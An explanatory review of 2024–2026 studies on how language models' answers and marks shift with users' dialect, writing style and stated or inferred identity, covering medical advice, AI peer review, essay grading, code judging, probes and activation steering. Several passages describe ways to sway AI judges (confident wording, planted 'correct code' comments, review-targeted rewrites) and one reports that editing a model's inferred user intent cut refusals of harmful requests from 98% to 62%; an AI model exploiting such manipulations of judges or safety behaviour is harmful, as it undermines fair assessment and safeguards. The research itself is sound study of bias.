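The differences were common but small. Llama 3's answers to Black and White users differed significantly on a little under half of the medical questions, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. But with thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The largest average salary gap was just over $400, or about 0.4% of a $100,000 salary. For yes-or-no answers, the average effects of gender and ethnicity in the study's charts were roughly 0.1 or less in log-odds. A change of 0.1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to about 52.5%. The effects may be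 smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the versions of the medical and legal questions on which each model was most uncertain.

The conversations differ in content as well as style, so style may not explain all of the differences that the title attributes to the way people talk. Some users may have stated their identity outright. In two of the three types of conversation, the researchers who built PRISM had asked people to discuss their values or something controversial. A user who has just argued for a conservative position might get a more conservative answer to the next question, whatever their style. Kearney and colleagues adjusted for the type of conversation, but not for its topic or the user's opinions.

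Ethnicity also overlaps with geography, since the vast majority of Black participants were from Africa. The results may not generalize to Black Americans, and a reference to a Nigerian university could affect an answer as much as wording does. The researchers kept these clues because real users reveal them too. The experiment is therefore a realistic test of whether different groups get different answers, but it can't easily separate the effect of style from the effect of these other clues.

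### Medical advice in a different tone

Wording can change a model's answers even when it isn't linked to any social group. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o rewrote medical cases in a colourful or an uncertain tone. The colourful versions used more emotional or colloquial language, and the uncertain ones included hedges or signs of anxiety. Other versions swapped or removed the patient's gender. Five models and ten physicians then decided whether the patient should manage at home, see someone in person, or have a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

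The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians on the original case. GPT-4o agreed with it 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the average physician, but its accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points when cases were reworded in the colourful tone. Qwen2.5 lost 15.9 points. MedGemma, a medical model, never lost more than 3.6 points, though it started with the lowest accuracy. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewording often made this worse.

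A colourful rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts. "My stomach is killing me" may suggest worse pain than "my stomach hurts", which a doctor might reasonably take into account. So Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after rewriting. Averaged over all four kinds of rewrite, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points, Qwen2.5's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but their stability partly reflects how the researchers selected the cases.

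Even typing errors and extra white space could make a model's recommendations less accurate in an earlier MIT study, as Zewe reports in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*.

### Judging two people side by side

Employers and teachers often compare people with each other instead of judging each one alone. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, examined whether dialect affects language models' judgments more when they make such comparisons. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model that they list as GPT-4.0-mini on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used.

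The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, which formed six opposing pairs:

- intelligence and stupidity
- calmness and aggression
- sophistication and unsophistication
- politeness and rudeness
- articulation and incoherence
- determination and laziness

In one condition, the model saw a single tweet. In the other, it saw both versions together and rated each. The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's d:

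d = average difference between the two ratings / standard deviation of the differences

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A small gap can still give a large d if it is very consistent.

Even when the models were given only one tweet at a time, they rated African American English worse on nearly every trait. The gaps were largest for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, the traits most closely tied to language. The effect was 0.59 to 0.69 for articulation but below 0.2 for determination. A model may have learned the common but mistaken view that African American English is broken English without inferring much about the writer's character.

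Showing the tweets together increased DeepSeek's effects by an average of 52%, making them large for every trait except determination. The effects also grew for most traits in the other two models. Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often increased the effects further. But some other versions of Llama did not consistently show more bias when given the tweets together.

Kondapally and colleagues suggest that direct comparison makes slight preferences stand out more. A model that sees one tweet at a time might rate both versions 4 for politeness, because its preference is too weak to change a whole-number rating. When it sees them together, dialect is almost the only difference, and a request for two ratings may imply that the ratings should differ. Opposing traits can add to the effect, since a model that rates one tweet as more polite also tends to rate it as less rude. The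 study did not test this explanation directly. Dialect might also matter less in a real ranking of job applicants than in these matched pairs, because applicants also differ in experience and in what they write.

The researchers tried to remove the bias from Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. They trained the model to give both versions of each tweet the score it had given the Standard American English version on its own.

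Fine-tuning reduced the effect for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time. The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the improvements, but according to its results section, the gaps for both grew. When the model saw the tweets in pairs, fine-tuning narrowed the gap for four traits and widened it for eight. One possible reason is that the target scores came from tweets rated alone, so the training may not have taught the model to compare two. A prompt asking for fair ratings sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but its effect depended on the exact wording and varied between runs.

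### The size of the effects

The table compares the main results. None of the studies includes the leading models of late 2026. Three of them use African American English from the same collection of tweets, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three independent samples would be.

| Study | Models | Texts | Outcome | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | 12 versions of five models, up to GPT-4 | Real tweets, some with human translations | Verdicts in imaginary trials | African American English: 6.6 points more convictions, 4.9 points more death sentences |
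| Bui and colleagues | Ten, including GPT-5 Mini | Real dialect passages with corrected AI translations | Choice of job for two writers | Less educated job for the dialect writer; GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 out of 1 |
| Abdullah and Orji | Ten open-weight models | Real tweets with human translations and AI-written Nigerian versions | Probability of negative adjectives | About 17% higher for African American English, 13% higher for Pidgin |
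| Kearney and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, Qwen3 32B | Real conversations followed by standard questions | Answers in five areas | Varies by group and area; largest average salary gap just over $400 |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | Five, including GPT-4o | Medical cases rewritten by AI | Accuracy of medical advice | 1.3 to 14.2 points lower where physicians' majority decision stayed the same |
| Kondapally and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.0-mini | Real tweets with human translations | Ratings on 12 traits | Worse for African American English; d for articulation 0.59 to 0.69 alone, usually larger in pairs |

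## Marks that change with the style of the same work

Essay markers and paper reviewers are supposed to assess the work regardless of who wrote it. To test whether an LLM judge (a language model used to score or review work) does this, researchers give it the same work in two styles and compare the marks.

### Confident and cautious versions of a paper

Macharla Vasu and colleagues did this with 504 papers submitted to ICLR for 2026, 12 accepted and 12 rejected from each of the conference's 21 subject areas. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four styles: confident, cautious, native English and non-native English. It had to keep every claim, number, citation and technical term. It rewrote one section at a time without seeing the rest of the paper, so that it wouldn't bring in material from elsewhere.

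The native and non-native versions differed in their range of vocabulary, set phrases and sentence structures. For example, a native version had "ought to preserve" where the non-native version had "should keep". Both versions had to be grammatical and good enough to publish. The differences were subtle, and most sentences in every version were identical to the original. The native versions scored 0.963 out of 1 for factual consistency and the non-native ones 0.982, compared with 0.895 for the cautious versions on the same check.

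Six models then reviewed the papers without seeing the authors' names. Each model saw one version at a time and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. The table shows the percentage of papers for which each version got the higher score. For the rest, the scores were equal.

| Judge | Native higher | Non-native higher | Confident higher | Cautious higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 14 | 20 | 8 |
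| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 21 | 40 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33 | 32 | 36 | 27 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24 | 19 | 52 | 9 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 19 | 17 | 36 | 10 |
| GLM 4.7 | 37 | 34 | 55 | 19 |

Depending on the judge, the native version got the higher score 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as the non-native one. None of these differences was statistically significant. GPT-5.5 had the largest ratio, and an imbalance at least that large would arise about 15% of the time if the model had no preference.

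All six judges significantly favoured confident papers, which got the higher score 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as cautious ones. The average score gap ranged from about 0.1 points for GPT-5.5 to 0.8 for GLM 4.7. The preference held for both accepted and rejected papers, although Gemini's was not significant for the rejected ones.

Small gaps in score can change the decision on a borderline paper. If a score of 5 or more means acceptance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers and only the cautious version of 2.8%. Some of these reversals are noise, because Sonnet also accepted only one of the native and non-native versions for 16% of papers. But the native and non-native reversals were split almost evenly between the two versions, whereas most of the others favored the confident version. Gemma and Qwen almost never changed a decision, because they gave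 nearly every paper a score well above 5.

Sonnet preferred confidently worded papers more strongly than GPT-5.5 or Gemini did, but its scores for the original papers were also closer to human reviewers' scores than theirs were. Sonnet's scores were closer to the human scores than one human reviewer's were to the other reviewers'. A conference that chose whichever of these three models agreed most with human reviewers would therefore have picked the one most affected by confident wording.

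Confidence also mattered more than native English when the two conflicted. For 126 of the papers, the researchers compared a native but cautious version with a non-native but confident one. Sonnet scored the non-native version higher for 24% of the papers and the native version higher for 4%. The other five judges also tended to favor the non-native version, three of them significantly.

The judges also scored each paper's soundness, significance, evidence and clarity. Four of the six gave native versions higher marks for clarity, but native wording had little effect on the other three marks. All six gave confidently worded versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, although the experiments and results were the same.

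### Hedges and boosters

The confident papers had fewer hedges and more boosters, such as "clearly" and "demonstrates", than the cautious ones. To separate the two effects, Macharla Vasu and colleagues edited the rewritten papers with word lists and simple rules. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of papers for which the edited version scored higher, then the percentage for which the unedited version did.

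| Edit | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add hedges to the confident version | 7 / 23 | 6 / 39 | 26 / 40 |
| Remove boosters from the confident version | 14 / 15 | 14 / 23 | 28 / 31 |
| Add boosters to the cautious version | 7 / 21 | 12 / 23 | 22 / 37 |

Adding hedges significantly lowered the scores from all three judges. The edited papers had 7.0 hedges per thousand words, about half as many as the cautious versions. For Sonnet, this still lowered scores by almost the whole gap between the confident and cautious papers.

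Boosters explain much less than hedges do. Removing them made a significant difference only for Sonnet, and adding them to cautious papers lowered the scores from all three judges. This may be because a sentence that contains both "clearly" and "may" reads oddly. The same problem could exaggerate the penalty for hedges, since inserting words by rule can make a sentence clumsy whatever the words are. A control that inserted neutral words would have shown how much of the effect comes from clumsiness. This is less of a problem for the main comparison, because a capable model rewrote both versions in full.

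A lower score for hedging isn't necessarily unfair, since some of the cautious rewrites also weakened the papers' claims.

### Rewriting a paper to raise its score

A confident rewrite doesn't reliably raise a paper's score. Compared with the original papers, the confident versions scored significantly higher with GPT-5.5 and Gemma but significantly lower with Sonnet and Gemini. Gemini's average fell from 5.29 for the originals to 4.74 for the confident versions, and only another 0.22 points for the cautious ones. Style may not be the reason, because Opus had instructions to delete every mention of an appendix, while the originals kept theirs, and a paper that points to further results may seem better supported. This doesn't affect the comparison between confident and cautious versions, because the deletions applied to both.

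Rewriting a paper to address the judge's criticisms raises its score more reliably. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each of 60 ICLR papers in light of an AI review of it. The average score rose by 0.45 points on a 10-point scale across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and judge. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

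These rewrites contained more emphatic words such as "robust" but also more hedges, which seems to contradict the penalty for hedging. But the rewriting model could respond to specific criticisms, and some of its edits changed the content by adding interpretations that the experiments did not support. Such changes may have raised the scores by more than the hedges lowered them. The result shows that authors can easily manipulate AI reviewers, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of style alone. *Review Arcade* (2026) reports that superficial automated edits raised the overall score for 36% of papers in one set-up.

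### Non-native phrasing in students' answers

In an earlier study of grading, *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) found a large penalty for non-native English. They wrote good answers to 20 questions in each of mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each answer in three ways: with grammar and spelling errors, in informal language, and with non-native phrasing. Two models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, marked all the answers from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore grammar, spelling and style.

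The models still gave the altered essays lower marks. The table shows the average number of points lost compared with the original essay.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six penalties were statistically significant, and some were very consistent. Llama's deductions for informal essays had a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, so most of these essays lost between 1.5 and 2.5 points. In mathematics and programming, the only significant effect was Qwen's 0.40-point deduction for non-native phrasing in mathematics.

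The study is small, and the researchers wrote the answers themselves instead of collecting students' work. Rewriting an argument in slang can easily make it less precise, so the informal essays may also have been slightly worse in content. But the penalties are far larger than any difference between native and non-native papers in the peer-review experiment, where nearly every judge gave both versions the same average score.

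One difference is that "non-native" meant different things. The rewritten non-native papers were polished prose with a narrower vocabulary, while the students' answers contained mistakes, such as "2x is becoming 8". But mistakes alone are unlikely to explain the penalty, because the essays with ordinary grammar and spelling errors lost less than half as many marks as those with non-native phrasing. Unusual phrasing probably matters too, and the rewritten papers had little of it.

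The peer-review experiment also used mostly newer and stronger models, which may be better at following an instruction to judge content. This can't be the whole explanation either, because Gemma 3 27B showed no significant preference for native papers, even though it is smaller than both of the models that marked the essays and not much newer.

The kind of work probably also matters. Rewriting a paper's prose leaves its experiments, tables and equations unchanged, while an essay is almost entirely prose. A judge can also check the answer to a mathematics problem directly, but it has to form an overall impression of an argument. The tiny penalties in mathematics and programming fit this explanation. Measuring how much each factor contributes would require the same models to mark essays and papers rewritten in the same ways.

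Style may also influence human reviewers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, which found preliminary evidence that academics rated the same scientific content lower when it was written in non-native-like English.

### Real essays by learners

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used real essays instead of rewritten ones. Gayed fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on 480 essays with human scores, then had it mark 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English exam by speakers of 11 languages. The human scores for those 12,100 essays are available only in three bands: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5).

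Within each band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The average gap was 0.21 points among low-band essays, 0.33 among medium-band essays and 0.30 among high-band essays. Of the essays that human raters had placed in the low band, the model moved 52% of those by speakers of the European languages into a higher band, and 34% of those by speakers of the East Asian languages. The number of training essays by speakers of each language did not explain the pattern. For example, Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers, but the model's scores were below average for Korean speakers and above average for Spanish speakers.

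These gaps could reflect real differences in quality within each band rather than bias. Human raters put 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers' essays. If German speakers write better English on average, their medium-band essays will also tend to be near the top of the band, and Japanese speakers' essays near the bottom. Each band spans a full point, so this could produce a gap of 0.3.

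Rewriting real essays could help separate these explanations. *Content vs. Form* (2026) does this to study score gaps between students from different socioeconomic backgrounds. A language model produces several versions of each essay that are meant to keep its meaning, and the researchers estimate how much of the gap comes from something other than content. They treat the result as a breakdown of the gap, not as proof of its cause.

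### Programs that do the same thing

Code gives researchers better control over content, because they can change a program's names or comments without changing what it does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 2,000 contest programs in five programming languages, half of them correct and half incorrect. They removed the existing comments and asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether each program was correct. They then made one of six changes and asked again:

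- add a comment saying "correct code"
- add a comment implying that an expert wrote the program
- add a comment such as "I'm new to coding"
- add comments that describe the wrong task
- replace each variable name with 24 random letters
- add a function that the program never uses

None of these changes affects whether the program works. It is important to test both correct and incorrect programs because a judge that becomes more lenient will be right more often about correct programs and wrong more often about incorrect ones. The table shows, in percentage points, how each change affected the share of Python programs that two of the judges called correct.

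| Change | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, incorrect programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct code" | +7.5 | +12.1 | +18.6 | +15.4 |
| Expert author | −0.1 | +2.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Beginner author | −5.1 | −7.9 | −11.0 | −6.1 |
| Wrong task | −24.2 | −19.4 | −15.5 | −4.8 |
| Random names | +2.6 | +7.7 | +8.8 | +11.7 |
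| Unused function | −7.0 | −4.1 | −3.5 | +0.5 |

Comments about the wrong task changed the judges' accuracy by an average of 15.3 percentage points, the largest of the averages that Moon and colleagues report across all judges and languages. Comments by a supposed beginner changed it by 5.6 points, random names by 4.3 and unused functions by 3.1. The claim that the code was correct had an even larger effect on the two Llama models, at about 25 and 29 points.

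Most of these changes alter more than style. The comments add claims about the program or its author, though these claims don't affect whether the program works. A judge that relies on a misleading description makes a mistake, but it isn't responding to someone's style.

The random names are the best test of style. Changing a name like `total_sum` to `zhVMfD` usually made the judges more likely to call the program correct, even though a human reader would probably find it harder to follow. Moon and colleagues tried names of different lengths with Gemini 2.0 Flash. One-letter names made it stricter, but random names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and longer names had a stronger effect.

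The judge may favour longer programs. When the researchers added eight unused functions, Gemini rated 89% of correct programs as correct, up from 80% with none. It also accepted 53% of incorrect programs, up from about 37%. The experiment with names therefore doesn't separate a preference for certain names from a preference for more text.

The researchers also had Gemini write test cases for each program before giving its verdict. The average effect of the six changes fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points for correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 for incorrect ones. But Gemini's overall accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to about 66.8%.

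These effects are larger than the negligible ones Jadhav and colleagues found for programming. One likely reason is that the judges could easily recognise good answers to that study's 20 programming questions. On the contest programs, the judges were often wrong even before any change, so irrelevant clues could more easily affect the verdict.

Moon and colleagues did not test indentation or spacing, so their results don't show whether layout affects marks. All six judges are also much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

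### Notes about code that stays the same

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how model judges respond to descriptions of a program. They asked three models to pick the better of two solutions to a programming task, one correct and one incorrect. In most conditions, they added a note to the prompt describing each solution, without changing the solutions themselves. Each note gave the same description to whichever solution came first. For example, one note called the first solution "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the second an unrefined draft.

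Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model for code, chose the first of two programs 61% of the time when that program was correct and 56% of the time when it was wrong. With a note describing the first assistant's tone as confident and constructive and the second's as hesitant, the model chose the first program about 92% of the time, whether or not that program was correct.

An unspecified GPT model was a much better judge, but the notes still affected it. When the correct solution to a repair task came first, the model chose it 83% of the time without a note and 93% of the time with the note about a refined revision. To save money, Zhao and colleagues did not test this model with the correct solution second, so the higher accuracy may show only that the note made the model more likely to choose the first solution.

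These results are a poor guide to how a judge would respond to real differences in style. A note that called the first solution "extended" and "highly detailed" made Qwen2.5-Coder much less likely to choose it. In Moon and colleagues' test, adding several unused functions made Gemini more likely to accept a program. The models and tasks differ, but a judge could easily mark down a program labelled "detailed" and still favor one that is actually longer.

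### Judging the text or the author

A judge can give a lower mark for style without inferring anything about the writer. Random variable names changed the verdicts on programs, even though they reveal very little about who wrote the code. For the informal essays, Jadhav and colleagues suggest that the models may associate informal writing with poor quality because formal writing dominates their training data.

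The peer-review experiment offers some evidence against the idea that judges infer an author's background and mark accordingly. The non-native papers were designed to suggest a writer with a different first language, but their overall scores were not significantly lower. The clues may have been too subtle for the judges to infer the writer's background, although four of the six detected enough of a difference to give the native versions higher marks for clarity.

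The essay results are harder to interpret. Language models can often identify a learner's first language from an essay, so a judge could have lowered the mark because it inferred that the writer was not a native speaker, or it could have responded directly to the unusual phrasing. Both explanations predict the same marks, and neither Jadhav and colleagues nor Gayed measured what the judge inferred about the writer.

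The comment "I'm new to coding" comes closest to showing that a judge's view of the author can affect the verdict, since it gives no information about the program itself. But it states the author's inexperience outright, so it can't show whether a judge would infer inexperience from coding style.

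## Whether a guess about the author causes the difference

The penalty for non-native phrasing in essays could arise by either of two routes:

direct route: style → mark

route through a guess: style → guess about the author → mark

Both can happen at once. The difference matters because stopping a model from guessing who wrote a text would prevent only the second.

### Telling the two routes apart

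If the two effects simply add up, then:

total effect of style = direct effect + (change in the probability of the guess × effect of the guess)

The last term is small when a style rarely leads to the guess, even if the guess has a large effect. In Tonneau and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-5.2 guessed that the user was Black for 9.7% of the prompts in African American English, and that guess was associated with a $1,239 difference in salary advice. If the guess caused that whole difference, and the model never made the same guess for prompts in Standard American English, dialect would change the average recommendation through this route by only 0.097 × $1,239, or about $120. This calculation assumes that the model either makes the guess or doesn't, but a weaker inference that the user might be Black could also affect its advice.

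If changing only the judge's guess about the writer changes the mark, style could affect marks through that guess. To test whether style affects marks directly, researchers can tell the judge who the writer is, so that style adds no information about the writer's identity. Any remaining penalty for style must have a cause other than the guess.

Researchers can also compare different cues to the same identity, such as a dialect, a name and a plain statement. If treatment depends only on the guess, cues that produce equally confident guesses should have the same effect. The comparison also helps to show whether a signal inside a model represents a guess about the writer. A signal that rises with non-standard grammar could stand for "informal text" or for "writer with little schooling". The second reading is more convincing if the signal also rises when someone writes, in perfect English, that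 they left school at 15.

### Stated and implied identity

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Irti Haq and Belén Saldías compared users who state their identity with users whose dialect only implies it. They gave two small open models the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", and asked for a one-sentence response. In some versions, the user began by saying "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", or the same with "White" or "Singaporean". In others, the user stated no identity but gave the instruction in African American English or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. In a control version, the user wrote in standard English and stated no identity.

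The study collected more than 24,000 responses. One model, Qwen3-VL 8B, never refused. The table shows how often the other, Gemma 3 12B, did.

| Identity | Stated by the user | Only implied by the language |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 28.9% | 5.4% (African American English) |
| White | 20.7% | 4.5% (standard English, the control) |
| Singaporean | 18.8% | 0.8% (Singlish) |

Gemma refused prompts in African American English slightly more often than it refused the control prompts. These figures don't support Haq and Saldías's description of the low refusal rates for dialect as a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets users past the model's safety training. The rate for African American English is low only compared with the rates for users who stated their identity. Even a White user who stated his race was refused over four times as often as one who stated nothing. Of the dialects, only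 Singlish was refused less often than the control.

Most of the refusals also had little to do with safety. Of 1,743, only 38 were outright refusals, and the rest were replies such as "please provide the full prompt". Haq and Saldías count these as refusals because the user didn't get the sentence they asked for. They argue that real confusion about a fragment shouldn't depend on the user's race. This argument works well for the gap of 8 percentage points between users described as Black and users described as White, because their prompts differed by one word. It is weaker for the larger gap between prompts that described the user and prompts that didn't, because the descriptions also included the user's sex and job.

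When the instruction was in African American English, Gemma's refusals rose less than one point above the control, far less than they should have if Gemma had treated the user as it treats someone who says he is Black. The experiment can't show why, because the researchers did not measure whether Gemma inferred the user's race. Gemma also had little evidence for such an inference, since only the instruction was in dialect and the sentence to complete was in standard English. The researchers drafted the dialect text with a language model's help and checked it against linguistic descriptions, not with native speakers. They used only one wording for each dialect (for African American English, "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), so a quirk of that wording could explain the result.

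The tone of the answers gives a better hint that dialect and stated identity affect the model differently. A classifier estimated how negatively each answer portrayed its subject, compared with the original Wikipedia sentence. Its estimate was 0.5 percentage points lower for users who said they were Black than for users who said they were White, but 0.6 points higher for African American English than for the control. If the model guessed race from dialect and treated the guess like a stated identity, the two differences would have the same sign. But both are tiny, and the comparison leaves out the refused prompts, most of which came from the versions with a stated identity.

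Hofmann and colleagues found the same reversal on a larger scale, with flattering adjectives for a named group and insulting ones for its dialect. Such reversals rule out the simplest version of the second route, in which treatment depends only on the identity the model infers, but they don't rule out the route altogether. Developers train models to avoid saying negative things about racial groups, and that training may take effect when the text names a group but not when the model only infers it. A model could then make the same guess in both cases and act on it only when nobody has named the group.

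German dialects show no such reversal. Bui and colleagues tested models with passages in dialect and also with prompts that contained no passage and only said that one writer "writes in Alemannic German dialect" and the other in standard German. The label produced more bias than the dialect, in the same direction. We would expect this if the guess matters, since a label leaves no doubt about who the dialect speaker is. Developers have probably also done less to suppress stereotypes about Bavarians than about racial groups. But the label may also have produced more bias because the passages came from Wikipedia, and someone who writes for an encyclopaedia may seem better educated than the label alone suggests.

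*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six common ways of signalling the same identity to seven models, across four writing and advice tasks. The effects of these cues were highly correlated overall, but they differed enough to change a study's conclusions about bias. A stated identity is therefore a rough stand-in for one that a model infers from style.

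### Telling the model who the person is

Experiments that tell a model who the author is can show whether a guess about the author could change how the model treats them. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, write feedback on 600 essays by 13- and 14-year-olds. They added one sentence to the prompt, such as "The student is Black / African American" or a note that the student had a learning disability, and left the essay unchanged.

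Feedback for students whom the prompt identified by race, language or disability often contained more praise and less substantive criticism. Style can't explain this, because the essays were identical. When the researchers gave only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the effects were smaller and less consistent. This is consistent with the difference depending on a guess about the student, since a name leaves room for doubt. However, the prompt asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs", so a sentence about the student's race, unlike a name or a writing style, looked like something the model was supposed to use.

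In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested a task where identity is plainly irrelevant. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to solve programming problems for a developer, using 18 descriptions that varied in nationality, gender and experience. Across more than 35,000 programs, the descriptions lowered Gemini's rate of correct solutions by an average of 1.54 percentage points. They raised GPT-OSS's rate by 3.4% to 5.7% for every developer described. Differences in the code's style and maintainability were negligible, and security flaws showed no consistent pattern.

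Every description helped GPT-OSS, so the improvement may come from having any description rather than from the identity in it. A control with an irrelevant description of the same length would have tested this. Up to 65% of responses contained some sign of the identity, such as a greeting from the developer's culture. A model's responses can therefore reflect who the user is with little effect on the quality of its work.

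### Reading a guess inside the model

To find out what a model infers without asking it, researchers look at its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes a text. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. For a user's age group, for example, it gives each group a score:

score(group) = w(group) · h + b(group)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights the probe learns for that group, and b is a constant. The probe picks the group with the highest score.

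*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024) made this approach well known. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and collected a few thousand conversations for each attribute. Probes on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 then identified the attribute with 94–98% accuracy. The researchers took this as evidence that the model forms an internal representation of its user.

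To check how much of that accuracy the wording of the conversations could explain, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on the same conversations using only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters.

| Attribute | Guessing | Wording alone | Probe on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% |
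| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% |

No probe's result differs clearly from the result for wording alone. A probe would have to be more accurate than wording alone to be evidence of anything more, and wording alone is already 98% accurate for age. Its accuracy is so high because the two models wrote the conversations to reveal the attribute.

The accuracy would be just as high if Llama 2 did have a representation of its user, so Garg concludes that the accuracy can neither establish nor rule out such a representation. A harder test would leave more room for the probes to outperform the word-counting classifier. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama 2's, its accuracy fell to 88% for age and 76% for gender. Chen and colleagues trained their probes on both sources together, so there are no comparable figures for the probes.

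In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) used a stricter design. They trained probes on introductions in which users either stated their age, gender, race or social status or gave no such information. They then applied the probes to conversations in which users didn't state any of these but asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with some group. A probe that had only learned to detect words such as "Asian" would not connect a question about miso soup with that group, so a probe that does is better evidence that the model inferred the group.

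After six rounds of questions on stereotypically Asian subjects, the probe on Gemma 2 9B classed the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. When the user asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers. This supports Tonneau and colleagues' caution about relying on a model's stated guesses.

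These clues were topics, not style. The probes also may not detect such guesses reliably. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained similar probes on prompts with explicit cues about the user. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on new prompts of the same kind but only 0.43 on real conversations, where they were scored against what the model inferred about the user. Probes trained on the real conversations scored 0.70 on real conversations and 0.72 on prompts with explicit cues.

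A model may represent a stated identity differently from an inferred one, which would help explain why the two can have different effects. But a probe trained on explicit cues might just learn to recognise the wording of those cues. The other probes succeeded in both settings, which suggests that the two kinds of representation overlap.

### Changing the guess and keeping the text

A probe shows that information about the user is present in a model's activations, not that the model uses it. Steering tests the use. Researchers add a chosen direction to the activations while the model is running and see whether its output changes:

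h′ = h + α × v

The direction v might be the average difference between the activations for users the model classifies as men and those it classifies as women. α sets the strength of the steering. Steering leaves the user's text unchanged, so it can isolate the effect of the model's guess about the user.

Neplenbroek and colleagues used steering to correct wrong guesses. Their models sometimes inferred, for example, that a user who asked about clothing design was a woman, even though he had introduced himself as a man. With steering towards the stated identity, the models rated the user's own group as the most probable by the end of the conversation in more than 77% of cases, and for many groups in all of them. The answers also mentioned that group more often. With too much steering, the answers became repetitions of the group's name.

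Steering towards "no information" mostly failed for users who had said nothing about their identity. When these users asked for advice or a story, the models' answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before steering. So the method could replace one identity with another but couldn't make the model stop guessing, as someone with an unsigned text would want.

Holmov and colleagues tried to find the part of a model's activations that carries its guesses about the user. Their method has four steps:

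1. After a real conversation, ask the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as gender, income and intent, and record the probability it gives each answer.
2. Compress its activations at the end of the conversation into a list of 128 numbers.
3. Give a second copy of the model the same questions without the conversation, and add the 128 numbers, suitably converted, to its activations.
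4. Adjust the compression and the conversion until the second copy gives the same probabilities as the first.

The second copy never sees the conversation, so any information it has about the user must come from the 128 numbers. When the researchers edited those numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's answer about the user changed to the intended one 78% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random change of the same size. The edits were not very precise, since answers about the other attributes also changed 37% of the time.

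In one example, the researchers changed the user's inferred income from middle to low, and the model recommended cheaper travel options in reply to the same request. In the best-measured effect, Llama normally refused 98% of harmful requests, but only 62% after the researchers shifted the user's inferred intent from hostile towards harmless. Changing the inferred gender had no more effect than a random change.

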